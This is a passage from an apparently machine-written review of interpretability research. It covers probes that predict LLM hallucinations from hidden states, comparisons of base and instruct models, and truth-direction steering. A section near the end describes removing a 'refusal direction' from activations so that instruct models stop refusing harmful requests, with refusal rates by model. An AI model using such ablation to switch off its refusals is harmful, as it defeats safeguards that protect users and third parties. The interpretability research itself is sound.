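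Most of this pattern follows from the definition. After "The capital of", the next token will almost certainly be "France", so "Paris" has a probability near zero whether or not the model knows the answer. The experiment shows when the output probabilities reveal which answer the model favours, but the activations may contain relevant information earlier, and a probe at position zero could still detect that recall is likely to fail.

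The height of the peak is also uncertain, because the paper describes wrong answers in two incompatible ways. In the main text, the average concept mass of the correct answer at the commitment step is 0.92 when the model is right and 0.77 when it is wrong. But an appendix describes this mass as essentially zero at every step when the model is wrong. Concept mass at the commitment step would separate right from wrong answers almost perfectly if the appendix is correct, but much less well if the main text is.

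The commitment step is hard for software to find. Choosing the step with the highest entropy, where the model's probability is most spread out over different tokens, identified the commitment step in only 20% of these answers and came within one step of it in 32%.

### Why a fixed position can mislead

A model asked for a short answer may begin with a line break or introductory words. Yeom and colleagues found that the Qwen3.5 base models with 2 and 4 billion parameters assigned a 93–99% probability to a line break as the first token. The base models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters did so less consistently. The instruct versions usually started with the answer itself, although the two smallest sometimes started with "The".

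Suppose two models wrongly answer "Toronto" when asked for the capital of Canada. One answers directly and then adds a comment, while the other writes four filler tokens before answering. The table shows which token each activation produces, counting every word and punctuation mark as one token.

| Position of the activation | Next token, direct answer | Next token, answer after filler |
|---|---|---|
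| 0 | Toronto | The |
| 1 | , | answer |
| 2 | which | is |
| 3 | is | : |
| 4 | the | Toronto |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that over many such questions a probe on either model has an AUROC of 0.70 at the activation that produces the answer, 0.62 four tokens earlier and 0.58 four tokens later. The direct model answers at position zero, so its AUROC falls from 0.70 there to 0.58 at position four. The model with filler answers at position four, so its AUROC rises from 0.62 to 0.70 over the same positions. The method used by Roy and colleagues would show opposite patterns in the two models, although their signals are identical relative to the answer. If a model used filler half the time, its AUROC might look nearly flat, as Pythia-6.9B's does.

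Filler can also make output confidence unreliable, since a model may give a high probability to a line break and a low one to its answer. In the Qwen3.5 base models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, a score based on the probabilities of the generated tokens had AUROCs of 0.30 to 0.32, so it tended to be higher for wrong answers. These models got 1–3% of the questions right, which leaves 30 to 90 right answers to compare with the wrong ones. The Llama base models reached 0.75 to 0.81 on the same score, so filler is not a problem for every base model.

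A difference between base and instruct models can't explain the pattern in Roy and colleagues' results either. They attribute the early peak to larger models "with structured post-training", but the largest falls after position zero are in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, which are base models with no post-training. Perhaps these two answered directly while Pythia-6.9B often began with filler, but the paper doesn't report the models' first tokens, so this is a guess.

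A simpler explanation for the falls is that many trivia answers are only one or two tokens long. By position four, the model has often finished the answer and is generating other text, so the activation may contain less information about whether the answer was right. This could happen in both base and instruct models, but it doesn't explain the flat result for Pythia-6.9B.

Exact-match scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it contains extra words, which creates another link between timing and correctness. Unless Roy and colleagues trimmed the responses first, every answer with filler would be marked wrong, and a probe at position zero could score above chance by predicting how the response will begin. Aligning the answers by commitment step and scoring them in a way that ignores filler would separate these explanations.

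### How well the question alone predicts the answer

The best evidence that a signal exists at position zero comes from studies with many more questions. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They read the activation at the last token of the question and used a very simple probe. It takes the average activation for questions the model will answer correctly, μ_true, and the average for those it will get wrong, μ_false. The score of a new activation h is its position along the line between them:

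w = μ_true − μ_false

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / |w|, where μ is the midpoint of the two averages

They chose the layer using 10,000 questions that they then set aside, so the choice didn't inflate the scores. The table gives AUROCs for probes trained only on TriviaQA. The other columns show results on new tasks: naming a city's country, a person's year of birth or an Olympic champion's country, doing simple sums, and solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

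| Model | TriviaQA | Cities | Birth years | Medals | Sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.758 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.796 | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.732 | 0.722 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.680 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.879 | 0.825 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
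| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.826 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |

The 70B model has the highest score on TriviaQA and medals, but the 32B model scores lower on TriviaQA than three of the four smaller models. With only one model above 32 billion parameters, the study can't show that the position-zero signal improves with size.

Roy and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but their position-zero AUROC was only 0.630 (approximate 95% interval 0.58 to 0.68), so sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies. The two groups found almost the same best layer (22 and 23 of 28). The number of training questions may explain part of the gap, since Roy and colleagues trained on about 440 and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues on more than 48,000. However, the latter group got good results from their simpler probe with as few as 160. Differences in prompts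 and scoring could also matter. Whatever the cause, Roy and colleagues probably underestimate how much information this model carries before it answers.

The probe trained on trivia was only about 50% accurate on GSM8K, but when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, its accuracy was 65–67%. The activations therefore contain some information about success at these problems, but in a different direction from the one learned from trivia. The models solved only 11–44% of the problems, probably because the prompt gave them little room to write out their working, so the results are weak evidence about models that reason at length before answering.

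### Does the probe detect recall or a hard question?

Some questions are hard for almost every model, and a probe could predict errors by detecting those questions. To test this, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a predictor to identify which questions each language model got wrong, using a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI model instead of the language model's activations. With logistic regression, this predictor outperformed the activation probe on TriviaQA for five of the six models. With a more flexible method based on decision trees, it outperformed the probe for all six, with AUROCs between 0.834 and 0.898.

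On new tasks, the activation probe usually did better than the logistic regression on the question's text. For cities, the probe's AUROCs were between 0.73 and 0.88, while the regression's were between 0.66 and 0.71. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the question's text doesn't. The transfer results support this, but a good score on familiar questions is weak evidence for it because, as the TriviaQA result shows, a probe may get much of its score from the question's topic and wording.

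In *FactCheckmate*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks on activations from the question and then removed its last one, two or three tokens. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the average accuracy across 14 of their models was 74.0% with the full question and 68.8% without its last three tokens. So here too, much of the signal was present before the model had read the whole question. In some questions, the missing tokens would have contained the detail that determines the answer.

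Alnuhait and colleagues' results on MMLU, a set of exam questions, are even harder to interpret as failed recall. From the question alone, the classifier was more than 90% accurate for most models. MMLU is normally multiple choice, but they removed the options and required an exact match. This makes a question such as "Which of the following is true?" almost impossible to answer correctly, and a classifier could learn to recognise that wording. They use a 50% baseline because they balanced right and wrong answers in the training data. But they tested every model on the same questions, so the balance in the tests may have varied between models.

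### What the answer adds

Alnuhait and colleagues also gave their classifier the activations from the answer. On Natural Questions, this raised the average accuracy of the same 14 models from 74.0% to 77.2%. This modest gain means that most of what the classifier could detect was available before the model answered. In six pairs of base and chat models, including the answer's activations raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 percentage points for the base models and 4.1 for the chat models.

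Yeom and colleagues found the opposite ordering on multiple-choice questions when they compared probes before and after one generated token. The extra token raised the average AUROC by 0.030 in four Qwen3.5 base models and by 0.005 in their instruct versions. Most of the base models' gain came from the 2-billion-parameter model, and without it the average was 0.014. The two studies used different tasks and measures, and together they give no clear reason to think that signs of error appear later in base models.

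The type of question seems to matter more. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) compares detectors applied before and after generation in five instruct models with up to 9 billion parameters. It also changes the usual probe in two ways.

One of the changes Miftakhova and Zaytsev made was to the training labels. A model that answers correctly with its most probable tokens may still be wrong when it samples at random, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as the label. If three are wrong, the label is 0.3, where the usual method might give 0. With only ten samples, this share has a standard error of up to 0.16, but it still distinguishes questions the model answers reliably from those it doesn't.

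The other change lets the probe use every token of the prompt. It learns a vector q and gives the activation h_j at token j the weight

α_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

It then adds up the weighted activations and applies a logistic regression. The table shows the average AUROC across the five models, using each model's best detector after generation.

| Question set | Before generation | After generation | Gap |
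|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.005 |
| SQuAD | 0.780 | 0.826 | 0.046 |
| HotpotQA | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.065 |

On Natural Questions, reading the answer added almost nothing. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it added 0.065 on average and 0.139 for Qwen2.5-7B. Miftakhova and Zaytsev attribute the wider gap partly to longer answers, but they also describe HotpotQA as a short-answer task. The number of reasoning steps and the longer prompts are therefore better explanations. On multi-fact questions, the model may retrieve some of the facts only as it writes.

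The HotpotQA figures may contain a reporting error. In five cases, the probe trained on ordinary labels and the one trained on shares of wrong answers have identical AUROCs to two decimal places of a percentage point, which would be an odd coincidence for separately trained probes. The study also doesn't show whether other prompt tokens contain anything that position zero lacks, because it compares the weighted probe with a probe on the average of all the prompt's activations, not with one on the last token alone.

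### Signals during long answers

In a long answer, the model commits to specific details at many steps, so one warning at the start can't show which names or dates are wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score every token as the model writes. They prompted models for detailed answers about subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then used web search to check the people, places, dates and citations in each answer.

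The probe applies the same logistic formula to every token, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. Obeso and colleagues chose the highest score because an error may be in only one part of a phrase, such as the final digits of "born in 2002". They first train the probe to label every token in a false entity, then gradually shift to rewarding one high score anywhere in it.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, which samples several responses and measures how much their meanings vary. Adding small trainable components to the language model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but this changes the model being monitored, so the 0.87 result better reflects what the original model's activations contained.

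Errors in the labels limit what we can conclude from these scores. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test on passages with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. At those rates, if a fifth of the entities in an answer were false, about 44% of the flagged entities would be false alarms. Obeso and colleagues also count an entity as hallucinated when the search finds too little information to decide, so a probe could gain some of its score by recognising obscure names, including real ones.

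The best place to look for the signal in a false phrase is probably the token that makes it false. Yeom and colleagues cite *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different From Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) among several studies that point to the importance of the first token. This fits how models generate names, because once a model has written "Tor" while naming a city, "onto" is likely to follow whether or not Toronto is the right answer. But the first token of a phrase isn't always the first wrong one. In "born in 2002", for example, only the year may be wrong.

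Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, whereas probes trained on short answers did much worse on long ones. A probe that does well on trivia may therefore do poorly at monitoring an essay. Their probes also detected false entities in text written by other models, so a probe running during an answer can evidently use the words already written, as a reader would. An AUROC of 0.87 during a long answer and 0.83 before a short answer therefore don't measure the same ability.

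## What instruction tuning changes in the hidden states

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Roy and colleagues concluded that a model of around 7 billion parameters needs instruction tuning before its signs of hallucination are clearest at position zero. They inferred this from two models. Between positions zero and four, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.029 in Qwen2.5-7B, an instruct model, and stayed flat in Pythia-6.9B, a base model. In the revised version, they call the contrast only suggestive, because the two models also differ in architecture and training text. Studies that compare the base and instruct versions of the same model give better evidence. They suggest that instruction tuning leaves a model's representation of truth largely in place, but they show less about whether it changes the signs of the model's own mistakes.

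### Two models that differ in almost everything

Roy and colleagues gave two main reasons why tuning might matter. Developers train instruct models to give helpful, accurate responses, which could improve the circuits that retrieve facts. A tuned model also learns to answer when asked and then stop, so it may have to determine whether it can retrieve the answer while it processes the prompt. Both ideas are plausible, but an experiment on Pythia and Qwen can't test them because the models also differ in other ways. Pythia, unlike Qwen, runs attention and the MLP in parallel in each layer. The two models also learned from different text, and Qwen answered far more of the questions correctly.

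The data are compatible with the same drop in both models, even though the drop was statistically significant in Qwen (before any correction) and not in Pythia-6.9B. Dividing each model's change by its t-statistic gives the standard error of that change, which is 0.029 / 3.05, or about 0.01, for Qwen. For Pythia-6.9B, the published figures are so heavily rounded that the standard error could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.10. The two changes differ by 0.030, which is less than one standard error even at the bottom of that range.

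The smaller models don't fit the claim either, since the two largest drops were in Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL, both base models. If tuning were required at 7 billion parameters, base models would have to show the early signal at 1.4 billion and lose it by 6.9 billion. Pythia-6.9B was also more accurate than either of the smaller models that showed the drop, which counts against the first version's suggestion that the early signal goes with higher accuracy. That suggestion was based on Qwen being the more accurate of the two 7B models.

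The first version then recommended position-zero probes for instruct models with more than a billion parameters, but its example, Pythia-1.4B, is a base model. It also claimed that a position-zero probe on that model would flag 66.3% of hallucinations, which misreads the AUROC of 0.663. The share of hallucinations a probe flags depends on the cut-off, and a low enough cut-off would flag every answer, hallucinated or correct.

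### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would compare a base model with its own instruct version. Roy and colleagues proposed a similar comparison as future work, using several sizes of LLaMA-2 or Mistral.

Both versions should also get the same questions in the same words. This is difficult because instruct models normally use a chat template, which wraps the question in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The last prompt token is then one of these markers, so the vector at position zero belongs to a different token than in the base model. Omitting the template avoids this mismatch but gives the instruct model input unlike the examples it was tuned on. Researchers could run both models with and without the template to see how much it affects the results.

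The base and instruction-tuned versions are also hard to compare because they get different questions wrong. If each version's probe is trained on that version's own errors, the labels differ, and the probes are therefore trained on slightly different tasks. One remedy is to report results separately for the questions that both versions get right or both get wrong, since their labels are identical.

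Including a model from partway through post-training would also help. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, and then train it further on preferences or rewards. If a change were already present after SFT, the later stages couldn't have caused it.

### Base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5

Yeom and colleagues came closer to a fair test by comparing the base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5 at four sizes. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They trained a logistic regression on the model's activations, taken before it generated any tokens, to predict whether it would choose a wrong option. The table shows the AUROCs for a middle layer and the last layer.

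| Size | Middle layer, instruct | Middle layer, base | Last layer, instruct | Last layer, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.624 | 0.503 | 0.637 | 0.602 |
| 2B | 0.718 | 0.553 | 0.716 | 0.691 |
| 4B | 0.838 | 0.742 | 0.798 | 0.750 |
| 9B | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.844 |

By Yeom and colleagues' own figures, the instruct versions led by an average of only 0.025 in the last layer, and the base model was slightly ahead at 9 billion parameters. This contradicts their statement that the instruct versions did better at all four sizes, by 0.08 on average. With 1,000 questions, the difference between two such AUROCs has a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 if their errors are independent, so most of the gaps in the last layer could be noise.

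The middle-layer results support the paper's conclusion much better. In that layer, the instruct versions scored higher at every size, by 0.096 to 0.165. They also scored higher in the next-to-last layer, by 0.053 to 0.165. The instruct versions' errors were easier to predict from these layers, and noise is unlikely to explain the difference.

The paper also compares the instruct models' range of 0.61 to 0.87 with 0.50 to 0.63 for Llama base models. But the tabulated instruct figures come from Qwen3.5, whose base versions reach 0.844, so this comparison again has the problem of mixing model families. The paper doesn't tabulate the hidden-state results for Llama.

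Yeom and colleagues interpret their results to mean that instruction tuning makes information about correctness available earlier. They point to the larger gain that the base versions got from one generated token, described in the previous section. Before that token, the last layer's average AUROC was 0.722 for the base versions and 0.747 for the instruct versions. After it, the averages were 0.752 and 0.751. The base versions caught up completely, as one would expect if they contained the same information but represented it one step later. Without the 2-billion-parameter model, however, the gap only shrinks from 0.025 to 0.013.

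Yeom and colleagues also measured the share of attention that the last layer gave to the question just before the model produced its first token. Over 500 short questions, this share was on average 0.09 higher in the instruct versions than in the base versions. They take this as consistent with the instruct versions retrieving the answer from the question at that moment. However, the base versions often began with a line break, which a model can produce without much attention to the question, so the difference in attention may come from the difference in format.

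### Better information or more predictable errors

AUROC may be higher after instruction tuning because the model's errors have become more predictable, even if the hidden states contain no more information about what the model knows. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, and it may choose a wrong option even when it has the relevant knowledge, for example because it favours the letter A. Instruction tuning would remove many of these errors. The remaining errors would mostly be on questions the model couldn't answer, which are the ones a probe has a chance of recognising in advance.

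Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model and its instruct version have identical knowledge and identical hidden states. In both, a probe can separate questions the model can't answer from questions it gets right with an AUROC of 0.85. All of the instruct model's errors are of this kind. In the base model, 30% of the errors are slips on questions it could have answered, and the probe can't tell those from correct answers. The base model's overall AUROC is then

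0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.745

This is about 0.1 lower than the instruct model's, which is close to the gap that Yeom and colleagues found in the middle layer at 4 and 9 billion parameters. Tuning would have changed only how reliably the model used its knowledge to choose a letter.

The paper argues that formatting can't be the whole explanation because even in the first layer, probes predicted the instruct models' errors better than the base models'. It puts this lead at 0.01 to 0.04, but the table gives 0.088 for the 2-billion-parameter model. In any case, a first-layer lead is weak evidence for better recall. The model has had little chance to look up a fact by then, so a probe there is probably responding to the wording or subject of the question. If that is enough to produce the lead, the more likely reason is that the instruct and base models make different errors.

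At the first layer of the 9-billion-parameter models, the probe scored 0.736 for the instruct version and 0.726 for the base, so it could predict many errors after very little of the network's computation.

Qwen3.5 also makes the comparison harder because its base and instruct versions perform so differently. On short factual questions, Yeom and colleagues measured an accuracy of 3.0% for the 9-billion-parameter base model and 29.4% for its instruct version. The gap may well be smaller on multiple-choice questions, but they don't report those accuracies. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.7% and 32.8% on the short questions. Comparing hidden states in that pair would be more informative because, although the two versions may have missed different questions, the probes for each would have had a similar mix of right and wrong answers to learn from.

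### Where a fact affects the judgement

Another approach gives the base and tuned models the same statements, so the labels don't depend on what each model gets wrong. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, comparing each base model with its instruct version and with an SFT model trained on Tulu, a public collection of example requests and responses. The statements cover topics such as cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, and include negated ones such as "The city of Kozhikode is not in India."

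They first used causal tracing, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the output. Each test used a pair of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to label the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". The procedure had three steps:

1. Run the true statement and save the vector at every layer and token.
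2. Run the false statement and save its vectors too.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the vector at one token i and one layer l with the saved vector from the true statement.

They repeated the third step for every combination of token and layer, and each time calculated

M(i, l) = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

A high value means that this vector alone pushed the model towards accepting the false statement. Together, the values show which layers and tokens matter in each model. In both families, the influential vectors were at the subject (the city), the object (the country) and the last token of the prompt.

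The maps for the base and instruct versions were almost identical. Across seven sets of statements, their correlation ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 in Llama and from 0.984 to 0.999 in Mistral. The SFT models gave similar figures, except for a correlation of −0.08 for Mistral on negated Spanish vocabulary. That model already gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on the false statements, which left little room for a replacement vector to raise it. Du and colleagues also tested facts taken from the Tulu examples themselves, in case tuning had changed the maps only for facts it covered. Those correlations were all above 0.996.

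Du and colleagues conclude that post-training doesn't change where models store knowledge. Their evidence supports this, but the correlations make it look stronger than it is, because much of each map would look the same in any model. The paired city statements are identical up to the city's name, so their vectors before that point are identical too, and swapping them has no effect. The last token's vector in the final layer completely determines the output, so replacing it with the true statement's vector always restores the answer "TRUE" if the model labelled that statement correctly. The researchers also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before calculating the correlation, which removes any disagreement among the less influential positions.

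For a single vector, the largest difference between the base and instruct maps was still between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the statements. The correlation between the Llama and Mistral maps would have been a useful baseline. These maps can be compared directly because both models have 32 layers and split the selected city statements into tokens in the same pattern. If two unrelated models also had a correlation of 0.95, then 0.99 between a base model and its instruct version would be much less impressive.

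"Storage" is also a loose word for what causal tracing finds. The method shows which activations carry information that affects the judgement, but the model stores its facts in its weights, which this experiment didn't examine directly.

### Old representations and new ones

Two models can use the same layers and tokens but represent a fact differently there. Du and colleagues tested this by copying vectors between models. Replacing a vector in the instruct or SFT model with one from the base model almost always pushed the judgement towards "TRUE", as expected. Copying in the other direction often failed to produce the expected effect. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of knowledge usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

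The first half of this conclusion is better supported. The later layers of the instruct model could use the base model's vectors, which should not have worked if tuning had replaced the old way of representing facts. The failures in the other direction are harder to interpret. The instruct model's vectors may represent facts in a new way, or they may contain the same facts along with information about how to respond, which could disrupt the base model. The size of the asymmetry is also unclear, because the results for copying between models appear only as heat maps, without a count of how often each direction worked.

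### The truth direction survives

Du and colleagues then looked for a truth direction in each model. They subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones, using the last token of the statement at layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral. To compare two directions u and v, they used cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity score is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Llama, the directions from the base, SFT and instruct models were highly similar. The paper shows the similarities as shades on a heat map and gives no figures in the text, but the next experiment measured numerically whether the directions are interchangeable.

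In that experiment, they trained a probe on the base model's activations and used it to classify the instruct model's activations. If tuning had moved the truth direction, this probe should have done worse than one trained on the instruct model. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on the sixth. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

| Test statements | Llama base, own probe | Llama instruct, own probe | Llama instruct, base probe | Mistral instruct, own probe | Mistral instruct, base probe |
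|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |

Overall, the base model's probe was at least as good as the instruct model's own. It scored higher in seven of the twelve comparisons and was never more than 2.3 percentage points behind. On average, it was ahead by 0.6 points in Llama and 1.9 in Mistral. This is the best evidence in these studies that a truth signal survives post-training, because both models were given the same statements and labels, and the probe was tested on a topic it hadn't been trained on.

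The first column also suggests a change. On cities, the probe from the Llama base model was 81% accurate on the base model's own activations but 96% accurate on those of the instruct model. True and false statements may lie further apart along the same direction after tuning, or tuning may have shifted all the activations slightly. Such a shift could raise accuracy without reducing the overlap between the two groups, because the probe's formula, p = sigmoid(h · t), has no constant term to adjust the cut-off. An AUROC would distinguish the two explanations, since it doesn't depend on a cut-off. The rise was much smaller or absent on most of the other topics.

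Du and colleagues left out the Mistral SFT model because it performed no better than random guessing in the probe experiment, and they decided that they couldn't draw useful conclusions from it. That is reasonable if the model was poor at the task. But a model whose tuning had disrupted the truth direction might get much the same result, so the claim that post-training preserves the direction has at least one unexplained exception.

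### Steering with the base model's direction

A probe can succeed on information that a model doesn't use, so Du and colleagues also tested the directions by steering. They added the truth direction to the activations to turn "FALSE" into "TRUE", and subtracted it to do the reverse. For false statements, they measured the effect as

effect = (D_after − D_before) / (1 − D_before)

where D is the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). If steering raised D from −0.9 to 0.8, for example, the effect would be 1.7 / 1.9, or 0.89. An effect of 1 would mean that the model had become certain that every false statement was true.

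In the instruct versions of Llama and Mistral, the effects of the model's own direction and the base model's direction never differed by more than 0.04 on the same statements. Across the six sets of statements, Llama's effects ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 with its own direction and from 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's. For Mistral, the ranges were 0.63 to 0.87 and 0.64 to 0.89, respectively. In one example, subtracting either direction changed the Llama instruct model's answer on whether Paris is in France from certainly true to certainly false.

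The later layers of the instruct model respond to the base model's direction about as strongly as to their own, so tuning preserved a direction that affects the output, which the probe transfer alone could not show. The evidence would be stronger with a control, such as a random vector of the same length, to show how easily these judgements flip. The model also only had to choose between two words about a statement it had just read, and turning "FALSE" into "TRUE" is a much smaller change than making a model recall a fact it has failed to retrieve.

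### Refusal changes more

For comparison, Du and colleagues looked at refusal, a behaviour that post-training is meant to change, since developers train instruct models to refuse harmful requests. Earlier researchers had found a direction in activation space that controls refusal. Du and colleagues calculated it as the average vector for 128 harmful requests minus the average for 128 harmless ones. Removing this direction from the activations should stop the model refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

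The table shows how often instruct models began their response with a refusal phrase such as "I can't".

| Instruct model | Requests and intervention | No change | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B | harmful, direction removed | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | harmful, direction removed | 85% | 4% | 13% |
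| Llama-3.1-8B | harmless, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | harmless, direction added | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen-1.5-0.5B | harmless, direction added | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the instruct model, far less than its truth direction did. In Llama, the base and instruct models' refusal directions also had very low cosine similarity. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly.

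Qwen is an exception that the researchers don't acknowledge. Removing the base model's direction cut the tuned model's refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as removing the tuned model's own direction. The Llama base model's direction also worked on Llama's SFT model in one of the two tests, where adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85%. The researchers suggest that this SFT model may simply be easy to push into refusing.

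The truth and refusal experiments also used different methods, which weakens the contrast between them. For truth, both versions of each model were given the same text, and the researchers took the vector from the same token. For refusal, each version had its own template, and the researchers picked whichever token and layer worked best. In Llama, they used the fourth token from the end in the base model and the last token in the instruct model. Two directions from different tokens could differ even if tuning had changed nothing. The difference in tokens can't be the whole explanation, though, because in Gemma both directions came from the last token and the same layer, and the transfer still failed.

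Base models also rarely refuse requests. Llama's base model refused 21% of the harmful ones, so the direction calculated from it probably reflects the difference between harmful and harmless topics more than a decision to refuse. The instruct model may have kept that representation of harmful topics and learned a new one for refusing. If so, it would be more accurate to say that tuning added a refusal direction than that it changed one.

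### Old features with new uses

Refusing a harmful request and declining a question for lack of knowledge are different behaviours, but a base model isn't specifically trained to do either. Instruction tuning can train a model to answer "I don't know", and doing this well requires some internal sign of which questions the model can answer correctly.

A language model may already have features that separate known from unknown entities before instruction tuning. Ferrando and colleagues found such features in a base model, and changing the same features in the chat version affected whether it declined to answer. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have connected existing features to a new behaviour. The features may have formed because they helped the base model predict text about familiar and unfamiliar names. If the "unknown" feature is active for an obscure footballer, a base model might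 still generate a made-up date of birth, while a chat model might decline to answer because it doesn't recognise him.

Other work that Du and colleagues review fits this account. Kissane and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model could also reconstruct the activations of its instruct version. This would be difficult if tuning had replaced most of the features, although a good overall reconstruction could still miss a few new ones. They also transferred refusal directions from instruct models to base models, so a base model can respond to an instruct model's refusal direction even if its own refusal direction is a poor guide to the tuned model's. Panickssery and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 had similar steering vectors for multiple-choice questions.

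Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one that compared 25 models) found a related pattern in a study of toxic language. They examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses. They found that it left the vectors that promote toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass them.

These findings make it risky to judge the effects of tuning from a model's answers alone. If an instruct model stops making up footballers' birthdays, tuning hasn't necessarily added information about which footballers are familiar. A probe on the base model might already have distinguished familiar footballers from unfamiliar ones.

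### Does tuning reorganise knowledge?

In these experiments, the same layers and tokens matter before and after instruction tuning, and the base model's vectors still work in the instruct model. The base model's truth direction works as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own. These results give little support to the idea, implied by the first version of Roy and colleagues' paper, that instruction tuning reorganises a model's knowledge, whether that means moving facts to new places or creating a new way of telling true statements from false ones.

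Instruction tuning seems to create some representations that the base model can't decode, and it connects some existing features to new behaviours. It may also make signs of a coming error appear slightly earlier, but Yeom and colleagues' results don't distinguish this from a change in which questions the model gets wrong.

All the evidence about the truth direction comes from models in two families, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, reading simple statements. It may not apply to the signs of a model's own mistakes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as described earlier, the direction that separated right from wrong answers supplied to the model was nearly at right angles to the direction that did so for text the model had generated. Instruction tuning could therefore preserve the first direction and change the second.

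None of these studies trained a probe on a base model's own errors and then applied it to the instruct version's hidden states before that version answered. This would be a small extension of Du and colleagues' method, and Llama 3.1 8B would suit it well because its base and instruct versions are about equally accurate on short questions. If the base model's probe did as well as the instruct model's own probe on questions where both versions were right or both were wrong, the early signal would predate tuning. If it failed on those questions while the truth probe still transferred, that would be the first good evidence that instruction tuning changes how a model represents its own upcoming mistakes.

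## What instruction tuning changes between the hidden state and the answer

A model's hidden state can contain the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. To produce an answer from the hidden state, the model has to score the possible tokens and pick one, and most names take several tokens to write. An answer can go wrong at any of these steps, so instruction tuning could change a model's answers, or its confidence in them, with little change in what a probe can detect in the hidden states.

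Yeom and colleagues examined the token probabilities of nine base models and their instruct versions. They conclude that tuning makes models commit more firmly to an answer, right or wrong, and that larger models increasingly make mistakes on questions they know the answer to. The first conclusion has fairly good support. The second relies on a measure that can count a model as knowing an answer when the model has only narrowed down the options.

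### A right answer split across several tokens

That measure is concept mass, the sum of next-token probabilities for all tokens that could begin the correct answer. In the paper's main example, the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral.

| Next token | Probability | Could begin the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | no |
| Saint | 0.244 | yes |
| C | 0.131 | yes |
| St | 0.115 | yes |
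| other accepted tokens | 0.011 | yes |

The correct answer's concept mass is 0.501, well above the 0.312 for "Mos", which presumably begins "Moscow". But greedy decoding always picks the single most probable token, and "Mos" is more probable than "Saint", so the model gives a wrong answer.

The example also shows a weakness of concept mass, which credits all of the probability of "C" to the correct answer even though "C" could begin thousands of words besides "Cathedral". Without "C", the total is 0.370, much closer to the wrong token's probability.

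### How often models fail this way

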